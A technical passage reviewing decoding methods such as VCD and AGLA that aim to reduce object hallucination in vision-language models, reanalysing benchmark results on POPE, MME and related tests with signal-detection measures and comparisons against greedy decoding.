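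Some of this apparent caution comes from wrong "Yes" labels in POPE. At the 9.3% error rate that Neuhaus and Hein found, about 420 of these 4,500 labels would be wrong, so many of the model's 1,047 supposed misses may have been correct answers.

Newer models can lean the same way. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "Yes" to only 40.9% of the COCO questions in *MHSA* (2026), which corrects the model's attention. The correction raised this share to 50.5% and F1 by 7.4 points. On POPE questions built from two other image collections, the same correction had different effects:

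| Images | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects365 | 73.5% → 90.5% | 5.7% → 8.0% | 83.9% → 91.2% | 2.21 → 2.71 |
| ImageNet | 68.2% → 90.2% | 2.6% → 16.9% | 82.8% → 86.7% | 2.42 → 2.25 |

The false-alarm rates and $d'$ follow from the reported precision and recall. On Objects365, the model became much better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones. On ImageNet, it became slightly worse at this, and its accuracy rose because it answered "Yes" more often.

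*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) found the opposite bias, toward "No", when it tested nine corrections on 3,000 adversarial questions. All nine raised precision but lowered recall, and their F1 scores fell below the baseline. F1 favors "Yes" answers, so it penalizes this bias. Accuracy, calculated from the same results, was higher than the baseline for eight of the nine, by at most 0.3 points.

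These results also expose a weakness of $d'$. One of the nine, uniform suppression, presumably penalises "Yes" equally on every question, so it shouldn't change what the model can distinguish. Yet its $d'$ was 2.14, compared with 1.95 for the baseline. The formula assumes that the evidence for present and absent objects is normally distributed with equal spread, which may not be true of real margins. Small differences in $d'$ between methods with very different thresholds are therefore unreliable.

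### VCD's shift towards "Yes"

Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without VCD, so randomness can't explain any difference between the two. They also built two deliberately uninformative methods. The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The second changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close, which in effect lowers the threshold for answering "Yes". The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with hit rates, false-alarm rates and $d'$ calculated from the reported accuracy and share of "Yes" answers.

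| Questions and method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 |
| COCO random, prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.71 |
| COCO random, lower threshold | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 1.77 |
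| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% | 1.74 |
| GQA adversarial, prompt | 80.5% | 55.9% | 86.4% | 25.4% | 1.76 |
| GQA adversarial, lower threshold | 76.4% | 65.9% | 92.3% | 39.5% | 1.69 |

VCD raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate on both sets of questions. On COCO's random questions, the model initially leaned towards "No", so hits rose by more than false alarms and accuracy improved by 1.5 points. On GQA's adversarial questions, where the model already leaned towards "Yes", false alarms rose by nearly twice as much as hits and accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

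The prompt's results depended on the model. On COCO's random questions, it improved scores less than VCD did with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and with Qwen-VL, but more with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 (90.2% against 89.2%). Lowering the threshold beat VCD for all three models on all three COCO versions. However, this method has an adjustable setting for how close the two probabilities must be, so tuning could have inflated its scores. On GQA's adversarial questions, it lowered scores even more than VCD did.

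According to Yin and colleagues, VCD improves accuracy when its extra "Yes" answers bring the share of "Yes" answers closer to half. This can't be the whole explanation. On GQA's random questions, VCD moved that share from 45.5% to 53.6%, slightly closer to half, but accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.0%. Lowering the threshold produced a similar share, 52.9%, and left accuracy unchanged. The same happened on A-OKVQA's random questions. VCD therefore seems to introduce some errors of its own besides moving the threshold.

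VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of "Yes" answers on all nine POPE subsets, by about 7 to 10 points. Accuracy rose on two subsets and fell on seven, with an average change of −1.5 points.

### Whether the shift depends on the object

Bendre and colleagues looked for this dependence inside the model. For each of the 9,000 COCO questions, they calculated how far, in log-odds, a subtractive method moved LLaVA-1.5-7B's margin. They then ranked the questions the model had answered "Yes" by how strongly the method pushed the answer away from "Yes". A useful method would place the hallucinations at the top of the ranking.

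They summarise this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random hallucination ranks above a random correct "Yes". If the shift is unrelated to hallucination, the AUC is 0.5.

| | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for detecting hallucinations | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Average shift on hallucinated "Yes" answers | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average shift on correct "Yes" answers | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
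| Hallucinations pushed further towards "Yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy with the method | 85.04% | 85.04% | 85.89% |
| Accuracy with the method's average shift as a constant | 86.48% | 84.93% | 86.43% |

VCD's AUC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55, so the test found no sign that VCD pushes hallucinations and correct answers differently. It pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards the wrong answer, so it could have corrected at most nine of the 257. SID's AUC was higher, but on average SID still pushed hallucinations towards "Yes", only less strongly than it pushed correct answers. ICD moved hallucinations in the right direction, but by only 0.17 on average, compared with a median margin of 3.16 on these questions.

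Label errors add some noise to this measure. If 1.7% of the "No" labels are wrong, as Neuhaus and Hein found, about 77 of the 4,500 objects labeled absent are actually present. The model probably affirmed many of them, so some of the 257 answers counted as hallucinations were correct.

Tests by Bendre and colleagues suggest that such noise doesn't explain VCD's low score. They built an artificial "oracle" shift that suppressed "Yes" when the object was probably absent. It scored 0.885 on the same questions and labels. They also added a selective component to VCD's real shift and increased it until the AUC rose detectably. This happened at 0.15, about one twenty-fourth of VCD's average shift.

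#### One constant for every question

In another control, Bendre and colleagues added the same number to every margin, which cannot distinguish one image from another. The best constant, 0.84, reached 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID, the best of the three methods.

They chose this constant using the same questions they scored, which favours it slightly, although a single number fitted to 9,000 questions can overfit only a little. The comparison in the last row of the table avoids this problem by replacing each method's individual shifts with their average. This raised accuracy by 1.4 points for VCD and 0.5 for SID, so the variation in the shifts between questions lowered accuracy on this benchmark.

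VCD's effect on the margin appears less uniform than the translation Bendre and colleagues describe. They report an average shift of 1.23 over all 9,000 questions and above 3 on those answered "Yes", so the average on those answered "No" must have been about −0.4. VCD evidently tends to strengthen "Yes" answers far more than it moves the typical "No", but it still changes enough uncertain "No" answers to "Yes" to raise the total number of "Yes" answers.

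The AUC test covers only questions answered "Yes", so it can't show whether a method recovers present objects the model had missed. The test with a constant does cover those cases.

#### What the layers contain

The model does have the information a selective correction would need. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether the object was present. By layer 8 of 32, its AUC was 0.958. A second probe, restricted to absent objects, predicted whether the model would hallucinate, with an AUC of 0.970 by layer 12. VCD's average shift on hallucinations was only 0.19 over the first twelve layers. It peaked at 17.88 in layer 19, and later layers reversed most of it.

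The output-layer results matter more than the timing or the probe results. The timing is weak evidence on its own, as the paper acknowledges, because a late shift can still carry information about the object. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information it detects.

The paper explains those results by arguing that the second view also contains information about the object's presence, so subtraction cancels it. This explanation fits ICD, which leaves the image intact and whose second view scored 0.940 on the presence probe. It fits VCD less well, because noise reduced the score to 0.777, so subtraction should have left some of that information.

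#### Object words in captions

Bendre and colleagues also recorded whether each method raised or lowered the logits of object words as the model wrote captions. On LLaVA-1.5, VCD raised the logits of 61.1% of the real objects in the captions and 66.5% of the invented ones. On all three models they tested, each method raised the logits of invented objects more often than it lowered them.

That comparison is biased against the methods because it counts only words that ended up in the caption, so it misses any invented object that a method successfully suppressed. A second comparison included all object words among the ten best candidates at each step. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, most real words and most invented words still moved in the same direction. SID on LLaVA-1.5 was the clearest exception, raising 58.7% of the real words and lowering 61.2% of the invented ones.

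Even this comparison is incomplete, because raising an invented word's logit does no harm if its competitors rise further.

### Comparing true and false candidates

*CONCOR*, by Chen and colleagues, measures those differences directly. Let $\Delta_w$ be the logit of a candidate word on the original input minus its logit in the second run. For a true object $g$ and an absent object $h$, the contrastive grounding margin is

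$$\text{CGM}(g,h) = \Delta_g - \Delta_h$$

Subtractive decoding adds $\alpha$ times this number to the true object's lead over the false one. A positive number raises the true object's chances relative to the false one's, a negative number lowers them, and zero leaves them unchanged.

The main test uses 2,000 COCO images. For each image, the model chooses from five objects, labeled A to E, only one of which is present. Of the four absent objects, one often appears alongside something in the picture, one fits the scene, one doesn't fit it, and one is random. The model answers each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and an image counts as correct if at least three answers are right. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the margin averaged over the four absent objects. The two middle columns count images whose answer changed from wrong to right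 or from right to wrong.

| Method | Average CGM | Positive CGM | Corrected | Newly wrong | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | – | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.029 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.393 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.279 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.254 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

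SID corrected the most images but also created many errors, because its shifts were large and were in the wrong direction on a quarter of the questions. Tripling the contrast strength $\alpha$ made those harmful shifts larger too, and SID's accuracy fell by 4.3 points. ICD benefited from a larger $\alpha$ because its shifts were small but nearly always in the right direction. VCD got worse with a larger $\alpha$, as expected from its slightly negative margin.

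The ranking of the average margins stayed the same on images from Open Images and Objects365, and when the experimenters deleted 10% or 20% of the object annotations. But ICD didn't succeed on every model. On the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, its average margin was −0.370 and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

A positive margin doesn't by itself prove that the second view added information. If the second run gave all five options the same logit, the contrastive grounding margin would equal the model's original margin, which is positive whenever the model already prefers the true object. Subtraction would only make sampling less random, which would improve accuracy without any information from the second run. Since *CONCOR* reports accuracy with sampling at a temperature of 1, this effect could explain some of the gains for ICD, SID and AvisC, but not VCD's losses.

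#### Hits and false alarms with sampling

*CONCOR* also reports both rates on the 9,000 COCO questions from POPE, again using LLaVA-1.5-7B with sampling. For comparison, the last row gives greedy decoding results from Bendre and colleagues.

| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 2.05 |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% | 1.99 |
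| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 2.13 |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% | 2.08 |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% | 2.18 |
| Greedy decoding | 76.7% | 5.7% | 85.5% | 2.31 |

VCD and SID raised both the hit rate (answering "Yes" when the object is present) and the false-alarm rate (answering "Yes" when it is absent). ICD lowered both, and only AvisC raised the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that AvisC suppresses hallucination, while SID's higher accuracy reflects a bias towards "Yes". They may be judging SID too strictly, since its hit rate rose by four points and its false-alarm rate by less than one.

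The comparison with greedy decoding weakens the case for AvisC. When a model is mostly right, making its answers less random raises the hit rate and lowers the false-alarm rate. Greedy decoding improved both rates and did better than AvisC on each. Improving both rates is therefore evidence of a real correction only when the baseline already uses greedy decoding.

AvisC also did slightly worse than sampling on AMBER's image description task, where 48.0% of its descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% for sampling. One reason may be the text AvisC writes before reaching an object word. The ordinary model's hallucination rate was 23.3% when it continued from an opening written by AvisC, compared with 21.3% when it continued from its own.

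### AGLA's hits and false alarms

Neither *CONCOR* nor the studies by Yin and colleagues and Bendre and colleagues tested AGLA, but An and colleagues report enough precision and recall data to apply the same test to their comparison of AGLA with greedy decoding. COCO's adversarial version has 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects. Greedy decoding had a recall of 76.27%, or 1,144 hits. Its precision was 89.44%, so it gave 1,144 / 0.8944 ≈ 1,279 "Yes" answers, of which 135 were false alarms. The same calculation gives AGLA 1,170 hits and 120 false alarms.

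| LLaVA-1.5-7B, greedy | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AGLA | 1,144 (76.3%) | 135 (9.0%) | 2,509 | 2.06 | 0.31 |
| With AGLA | 1,170 (78.0%) | 120 (8.0%) | 2,550 | 2.18 | 0.32 |

Both rates improved, and the criterion hardly moved. A threshold shift can't produce this pattern, because it would move both rates in the same direction.

Yin and colleagues' prompt can be compared with AGLA because their greedy baselines on these questions were almost identical. Asking for "Yes" where possible raised the hit rate to 77.7%, about the same as AGLA's, but also raised the false-alarm rate to 10.3%. With AGLA, the model said "Yes" to about 35 fewer absent objects, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors even if the two sets of answers are treated as coming from independent samples of questions.

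#### How certain is the improvement?

The evidence for each rate separately is weaker when the comparison is with plain greedy decoding. Hits rise by 1.7 points and false alarms fall by 1.0 point. If the two runs had used different questions, the standard errors of these changes would be about 1.5 and 1.0 points respectively, and neither change would be statistically significant.

The runs used the same questions, so the uncertainty is probably smaller, but it depends on how many answers changed in each direction. An and colleagues give only the totals. A net fall of 15 false alarms could have come about in several ways:

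| False alarms removed | False alarms added | Net change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 15 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 45 | 1.5 |

The fall would be significant at the usual 5% level if AGLA changed no more than 58 answers about absent objects. The 26 additional hits would be significant if it changed no more than about 175 answers about present objects. These calculations again treat the questions as independent. Publishing the paired counts would show whether these changes are significant. It would also show how many answers AGLA changed from right to wrong, which Yin and colleagues recommend reporting for any such method.

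Label errors also matter at this scale. If 1.7% of the "No" labels in this version are wrong, about 25 questions are mislabeled, which is more than the drop of 15 in false alarms.

An and colleagues' tests of $\beta$ support the rise in hits better than the fall in false alarms. At $\beta = 1$, where AGLA reduces to greedy decoding, there were 1,144 hits and about 138 false alarms. At 0.01 there were 1,183 hits and 141 false alarms, which is still better discrimination than at $\beta = 1$, but at 0.1 there were 1,176 hits and 152 false alarms, which is much closer to a shift towards "Yes". These runs used sampling and $\alpha = 3$, so some of the differences may be chance. The masked image seems to be more reliable at helping the model find objects that are present than at stopping it from inventing objects.

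#### The standard settings

An and colleagues' main tests use sampling. On the adversarial questions from all three image collections, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's hit rate from 76.8% to 86.5%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 24.7% to 31.9%. From the same starting rates, AGLA raised the hit rate to 82.1% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 19.8%.

As with accuracy, most of this improvement disappears when AGLA is compared with greedy decoding. Averaged over the nine POPE subsets, AGLA with sampling had a hit rate of 82.1% and a false-alarm rate of 12.2%. In Yin and colleagues' results, greedy decoding had rates of 81.6% and 11.9%. At its standard settings, AGLA therefore distinguished present from absent objects about as well as greedy decoding did, without a noticeable bias either way.

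Results from another group suggest the same. *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (2026) reports AGLA accuracies of 89.20%, 85.50% and 79.37% on COCO's random, popular and adversarial questions. These are close to the accuracies *Revisit What You See* reports for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. Across COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, the two accuracies in each of the nine pairs differ by at most 0.4 points. The two papers may have used different setups, so this is only suggestive. In both, the model answered "Yes" much more readily than in An and colleagues' tests, with a false-alarm rate of about 30% on COCO's adversarial questions. If the setups do match, AGLA did nothing to correct that tendency.

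### Which criticisms apply to adding scores

AGLA adds the scores from the two images, so the explanation that subtraction cancels useful information doesn't apply to it. If both images provide evidence that an object is present, adding their scores accumulates that evidence, along with any shared mistakes. AGLA's matching model also provides information that VCD lacks.

VCD's one-way push towards "Yes" doesn't carry over directly to AGLA either. VCD pushes that way because it subtracts a view that leans towards "No". AGLA adds its second view, so if the mask hid an object and made that view lean towards "No", the answer would also move towards "No". In the greedy comparison, the share of "Yes" answers barely changed, from 42.6% to 43.0%, though opposite shifts on different kinds of question could cancel out in that average.

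Constant shifts are still a relevant control, but how much they undermine AGLA's result depends on the question set. On COCO's adversarial questions, Yin and colleagues' lower threshold left accuracy at 83.6%, so a change in threshold probably doesn't explain AGLA's 85.0%. On the random questions, the lower threshold raised accuracy from 87.1% to 89.6%, while AGLA at its standard settings scored 87.5%. The lower threshold scored higher there by accepting more than twice as many false alarms, which makes it a poor choice for reducing invented objects.

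The selectivity AUC would need a change before it could test AGLA. A second copy of the original image adds no information, but it would probably score well above 0.5 because correct "Yes" answers tend to have larger margins than hallucinated ones. *CONCOR*'s margin has a similar problem. Its equivalent for addition is the true object's lead on the masked image, which is positive whenever the model favours the right answer on that image.

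A better test would measure whether the masked image's margin helps predict an object's presence once the original margin is known. Researchers could fit one classifier to the original margin alone and another to both margins, then compare them on images that neither had seen. Fitting would set the first classifier's threshold, so a bias towards "Yes" or "No" would give the second no advantage. Adding BLIP-ITM's similarity score as a third input would show whether the vision-language model's output on the masked image adds information beyond the matching model's own estimate.

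## Which tasks, models and settings benefit or suffer

POPE tests only whether a model can tell if an object is in an image. People also use vision-language models to read signs, count things, compare positions and solve problems, and a mask that makes an object easier to find could hide parts of the image needed for these tasks.

### Perception tasks on MME

MME is the broadest test An and colleagues ran. The table gives their scores on its ten perception subtasks, each out of 200. All methods use sampling.

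| Subtask | LLaVA-1.5, sampling | VCD | AGLA | InstructBLIP, sampling | VCD | AGLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 92.0 | 104.0 | 135.0 | 80.8 | 82.5 | 70.0 |
| Landmarks | 130.0 | 140.5 | 160.1 | 131.7 | 141.0 | 135.8 |
| Counting | 124.7 | 138.3 | 153.9 | 62.2 | 61.7 | 63.3 |
| Existence | 175.7 | 184.7 | 195.0 | 161.7 | 170.0 | 180.0 |
| Position | 114.0 | 128.7 | 129.4 | 63.3 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
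| Artworks | 102.2 | 109.6 | 116.1 | 96.9 | 103.1 | 97.5 |
| Celebrities | 113.6 | 120.9 | 127.0 | 94.8 | 104.4 | 96.6 |
| Colour | 151.0 | 153.0 | 161.7 | 114.4 | 114.4 | 119.4 |
| Posters | 127.8 | 132.1 | 137.1 | 120.4 | 121.1 | 130.4 |
| Scenes | 148.3 | 152.2 | 157.4 | 143.0 | 140.8 | 150.6 |
| Total | 1279.2 | 1364.0 | 1472.7 | 1069.4 | 1096.1 | 1109.1 |

With LLaVA-1.5, AGLA beat sampling on every subtask. The gain was largest for reading text, but that subtask has only 20 images and 40 questions, so one answer can change the score by up to 7.5 points. The 30-point gain on landmarks is more reliable because that subtask has about 400 questions. On position, VCD scored within a point of AGLA without hiding any part of the image, so the mask probably contributed little to AGLA's gain there.

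InstructBLIP gained much less, and its score for reading text fell by 10.8 points. This drop is weak evidence that masks interfere with reading, because two changed answers would be enough to produce it. An and colleagues also set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1 for this model on MME, so the masked image counted for only a tenth as much as the original. InstructBLIP's scores for counting and position were below the 75 points expected from random guessing, so small changes there are hard to interpret.

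### MME with greedy decoding

Yin and colleagues measured MME scores with both sampling and greedy decoding. They don't name the model next to these results, but it is probably LLaVA-1.5, because their totals for sampling and VCD are within three points of An and colleagues' totals for that model. Cognition is MME's name for its four reasoning subtasks.

| Decoding | Perception, An and colleagues | Perception, Yin and colleagues | Cognition, Yin and colleagues |
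|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1279.2 | 1282.1 | 286.7 |
| VCD with sampling | 1364.0 | 1361.7 | 278.6 |
| Sampling with the plausibility constraint | – | 1392.4 | 302.6 |
| AGLA with sampling | 1472.7 | – | – |
| Greedy decoding | – | 1475.1 | 349.6 |
| VCD with greedy decoding | – | 1389.9 | 294.6 |

AGLA and greedy decoding both gained about 193 points over sampling. As on POPE, AGLA in its standard configuration did about as well as greedy decoding, which needs no mask or second run. Yin and colleagues give only totals, so AGLA could still be better than greedy decoding on some subtasks and worse on others. The large gain on reading text, for example, might come entirely from making answers less random.

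MME's scoring makes sampling look especially bad. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% on every question. Greedy decoding always answers correctly and scores 200. Sampling answers 70% of the questions correctly and gets both questions about an image right 49% of the time, so it scores 70 + 49 = 119.

### Damage to general ability

With greedy decoding, VCD lowered the perception score by 85 points and the cognition score by 55, or about 16%. With sampling, the plausibility constraint alone raised the cognition score by 16 points, while full VCD, which includes the constraint, lowered it by 8. The subtraction step therefore seems to have lowered the score by more than the constraint raised it. VCD also lowered the greedy decoding score on NoCaps, a captioning benchmark, from 83.8 to 81.2.

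Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, found smaller losses when they applied VCD to LLaVA-1.5. The model's score fell from 58.6 to 57.0 on SEED-Bench (general image understanding), from 27.9 to 27.0 on MathVista (visual maths problems) and from 34.6 to 33.1 on MMMU (university-level questions). It rose from 30.2 to 31.3 on MMStar, whose questions can't be answered without the image.

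These losses may not carry over to AGLA, which adds its second set of scores. The AGLA paper reports only the perception half of MME, so it has no cognition score to compare.

### Questions that a mask could damage

A mask is most likely to do harm when the evidence for an answer is spread across the image, or when the matching model fails to identify the relevant part. The risks below are inferred from how AGLA works. Existing tests provide little information about them, because a benefit from less random sampling could hide a moderate loss from the mask.

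Masking may help less with questions about the whole scene. A kitchen is recognisable from the cooker, sink and worktops together, and a mask that keeps only the best match for "kitchen" removes some of this evidence. AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's score on MME's scene questions by 9 points compared with sampling, one of its smallest gains. The gain may be small because the mask removed useful evidence, or simply because sampling already did fairly well on these questions.

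For questions about two distant objects, both need to stay visible. If the question is whether a dog is to the left of a car, and the car matches the text much better than the dog, the mask could hide the dog. AGLA does have an advantage over cropping here, because blacking out pixels leaves the rest of the image in place.

Small text is a problem for the saliency map. GradCAM gives one score to each patch, and a line of small print may fit into a few patches. BLIP-ITM also learned from captions, which describe a sign more often than they transcribe it, so its map might locate the sign without covering every letter. A partly hidden word can then look like a different word. LLaVA-1.5 improved at reading text on MME, which suggests that the mask usually left enough text visible in those images. A page of dense print would be a harder test, because nearly every region is text and the mask must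 still hide part of the page.

Counting poses a similar difficulty. The matching model can recognise "chairs" from one or two clear examples, so the map may give low scores to chairs that are partly hidden or far away. The masked image would then push the model towards undercounting. LLaVA-1.5's counting score rose by 29 points over sampling, but a comparison with greedy decoding on crowded scenes would be more informative.

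Long descriptions may suffer because the mask stays fixed while the subject changes. A caption might begin with a skateboarder and move on to the buildings behind him, which the mask may have hidden. AGLA still raised recall on CHAIR, so its other effects outweighed any such loss. Measuring recall separately for the main subject and the background would be useful.

The plausibility constraint confines all these kinds of damage to answers about which the model was already unsure.

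#### Conversations with earlier mistakes

Masking also does not counteract a wrong answer earlier in a conversation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs*. They used MMHalSnowball, a benchmark of 4,973 questions that can each follow a truthful or a false conversation. LLaVA-1.5 answered 71.0% correctly with no earlier conversation and 14.7% after a false one. VCD raised accuracy after a false conversation only to 17.6%.

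The study didn't test AGLA. AGLA gives the same text to both runs of the model, so a false statement in that text would influence both sets of scores, and adding them could make the model more confident in the error. The study's own method, which reached 48.3%, reduces the attention the model pays to doubtful earlier answers and leaves previous answers out of one of its runs.

### Newer models

*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* uses AGLA as one of its baselines on three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kimi-VL-Thinking activates only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. Ocean-R1 and R1-Onevision are 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows the paper's accuracy figures without and with AGLA.

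| Benchmark | Kimi-VL-Thinking | Ocean-R1 | R1-Onevision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 63.5 → 67.3 | 54.6 → 57.5 | 59.9 → 60.2 |
| MathVision | 56.2 → 58.9 | 20.1 → 23.7 | 33.5 → 37.0 |
| MMStar | 59.8 → 63.8 | 45.2 → 48.5 | 56.3 → 54.5 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.3 → 69.3 | 59.8 → 63.0 | 68.5 → 68.1 |
| HallusionBench | 64.8 → 61.4 | 49.4 → 45.2 | 58.3 → 55.7 |

AGLA improved the maths scores of all three models, although the 0.3-point gain on MathVista is well within the reported uncertainty. It lowered all three scores on HallusionBench, the only one of the five benchmarks designed to test hallucination. VCD raised those scores by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

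HallusionBench has 1,129 questions about 346 figures, including charts, maps and optical illusions. Masking may do more harm to these figures than to photographs, because an illusion often depends on how a shape compares with its surroundings, and a chart is hard to read without its axes or legend. But this can't be the whole explanation, because AGLA did better on MathVista, which also contains charts and diagrams.

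Sampling less randomly could explain some of the gains in maths, because one badly chosen word can make the rest of a long solution wrong. It is less likely to explain the losses on HallusionBench, at least for the two models that were right more often than wrong. The masked image itself may have caused those losses.

A search found no AGLA results on InternVL3 or LLaVA-NeXT, although *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* includes an implementation for LLaVA-NeXT. The nearest substitute is Li and colleagues' method, which works much like AGLA when there is no earlier conversation. It makes five overlapping views of the image, centred on the four corners and the middle, and fades the rest of the picture in each. BLIP-ITM picks the view that best fits the question, and the method adds the scores from that view, with a weight of 0.75, to those from the full image. The next table gives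 accuracy on the final questions of VisDiaHalBench, a dialogue benchmark, asked without the preceding conversation.

| Model | Sampling | With the added view | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.2 | 83.1 | 5.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.8 | 76.1 | 6.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6 | 78.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.5 | 75.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.9 | 81.5 | 0.7 |

The baseline again samples at a temperature of 1. If the two views gave the same scores, adding them at this weight would be equivalent to lowering the temperature to 0.57. The method also applies a plausibility constraint. The small gains on the Qwen models could mean that sampling harms these models less, that the regional view adds little information to the full image, or both.

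Other decoding fixes also help less on some newer models. In *ONLY* (2025), VCD raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on POPE's COCO questions from 85.7% to 87.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 86.7% to 87.1% for the larger one. *SAVAA* (2026) compares four methods that strengthen attention to the image. On POPE's random questions, the unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.2%, and none of the four methods improved on that, but the best one raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy from 91.0% to 92.3%.

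AGLA improves Qwen-VL and MiniCPM-V slightly on POPE, which fits this pattern. An and colleagues didn't test models above 13 billion parameters and left them to future work.

### Medical images and video

No test of AGLA on medical images turned up either, and there is reason to doubt it would work on them unchanged. BLIP-ITM was trained on ordinary captions, so it may not recognise a fracture or a small tumour. Black pixels are also a poor way to hide part of an X-ray. Air appears black on X-rays, so a masked patch of lung could resemble a disease the patient doesn't have.

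Work on other decoding methods gives some reason for caution in medicine. *VGS-Decoding* (2026) reports that existing methods often fail on medical questions, and it tests a replacement on three medical models. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomical Region-Guided Contrastive Decoding*, argue that a correction applied to the whole image can be unreliable in clinical use. Their method uses a mask of the relevant anatomy to adjust the tokens, the attention and the final scores.

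*Counterfactual Anatomy-guided Spatial-Temporal Decoding for Annotation-Free Hallucination Mitigation in Medical VLMs* (2026) does not need someone to supply that mask. A medical segmentation model proposes regions, and the method hides them to find which ones reduce the likelihood of the answer most. This may be a better way to choose a region than GradCAM on a general-purpose matching model, because it measures how regions affect the output of the model that will answer. However, it requires several extra runs for each question.

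The search found no tests on video, which An and colleagues list as future work. BLIP-ITM scores one image at a time, so AGLA would have to make a mask for every frame or reuse one across many. Separate masks might hide an object in some frames and show it in others, which could look like movement. Reusing one mask would fail when the object moves. For questions about what happened first, the frame that best matches the question may also not be the one that answers it.

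### Running cost

AGLA requires one forward and one backward pass through the matching model for each prompt, and a second run of the vision-language model for every token. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5, An and colleagues measured 0.69 seconds per question for AGLA, 0.56 for VCD and 1.64 for OPERA. VCD also runs the vision-language model twice, so most of the 0.13-second difference between AGLA and VCD is probably time spent making the mask. With the smaller matching model, AGLA took 0.63 seconds.

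These timings leave out ordinary greedy decoding, the comparison that matters most to users. According to *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), a VCD step takes about twice as long as a greedy step. If the same ratio held here, greedy decoding would take about 0.28 seconds per question, and AGLA would take about two and a half times as long for similar accuracy.

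Making the mask takes up a smaller share of the total computation as answers get longer, because AGLA makes it only once. The second run, on the masked image, continues for as long as the model writes. It also uses extra memory, since the model has to store its intermediate results for both images. Running the two images in parallel can save time, but it doesn't reduce this extra memory use.

On the reasoning benchmarks above, AGLA's measured overhead ranged from 5% on MMStar to 67% on MathVision. VCD's ranged from 36% to 146% in the same tests, which is odd because AGLA does a similar amount of decoding and also makes a mask. Differences in answer length or implementation might explain this, so these figures are only a rough guide.

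### Tuning

For InstructBLIP, An and colleagues gave the masked image 20 times as much weight on POPE as on MME, although both benchmarks ask yes-or-no questions. They don't explain why. A plausible reason is that a heavily weighted masked image worked less well on MME's wider range of questions. Someone who deploys AGLA for general use can't know which kind of question will come next, so they would have to use one setting for all of them.

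Other decoding methods need similar adjustments. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) sets the strength of its correction to 2.4 for LLaVA-1.5, 1.4 for Qwen-VL and 0.3 for MiniGPT-4. Choosing such values properly requires labelled examples separate from the test questions, which greedy decoding doesn't need because it has nothing to tune.

### Access to the model

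AGLA needs access to the logits, which is straightforward when a model's weights are public. Many closed models, however, return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. Greedy decoding is easier to obtain because standard interfaces to language models commonly offer it, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of decoding methods.

For a one-word answer, a few probabilities would be enough. The logarithm of a token's probability differs from its logit by a constant that is the same for every token, so the constant cancels in the margin:

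$$\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}) = z(\text{Yes}) - z(\text{No}) = m$$

A user could send a yes/no question once with the original image and once with the masked one, and combine the two margins between "Yes" and "No" with AGLA's formula. This works only if the provider returns the probabilities of both answers and the model answers without reasoning first. Captioning this way is rarely practical because it would need two requests for every token and a way to make the model continue from a given text.

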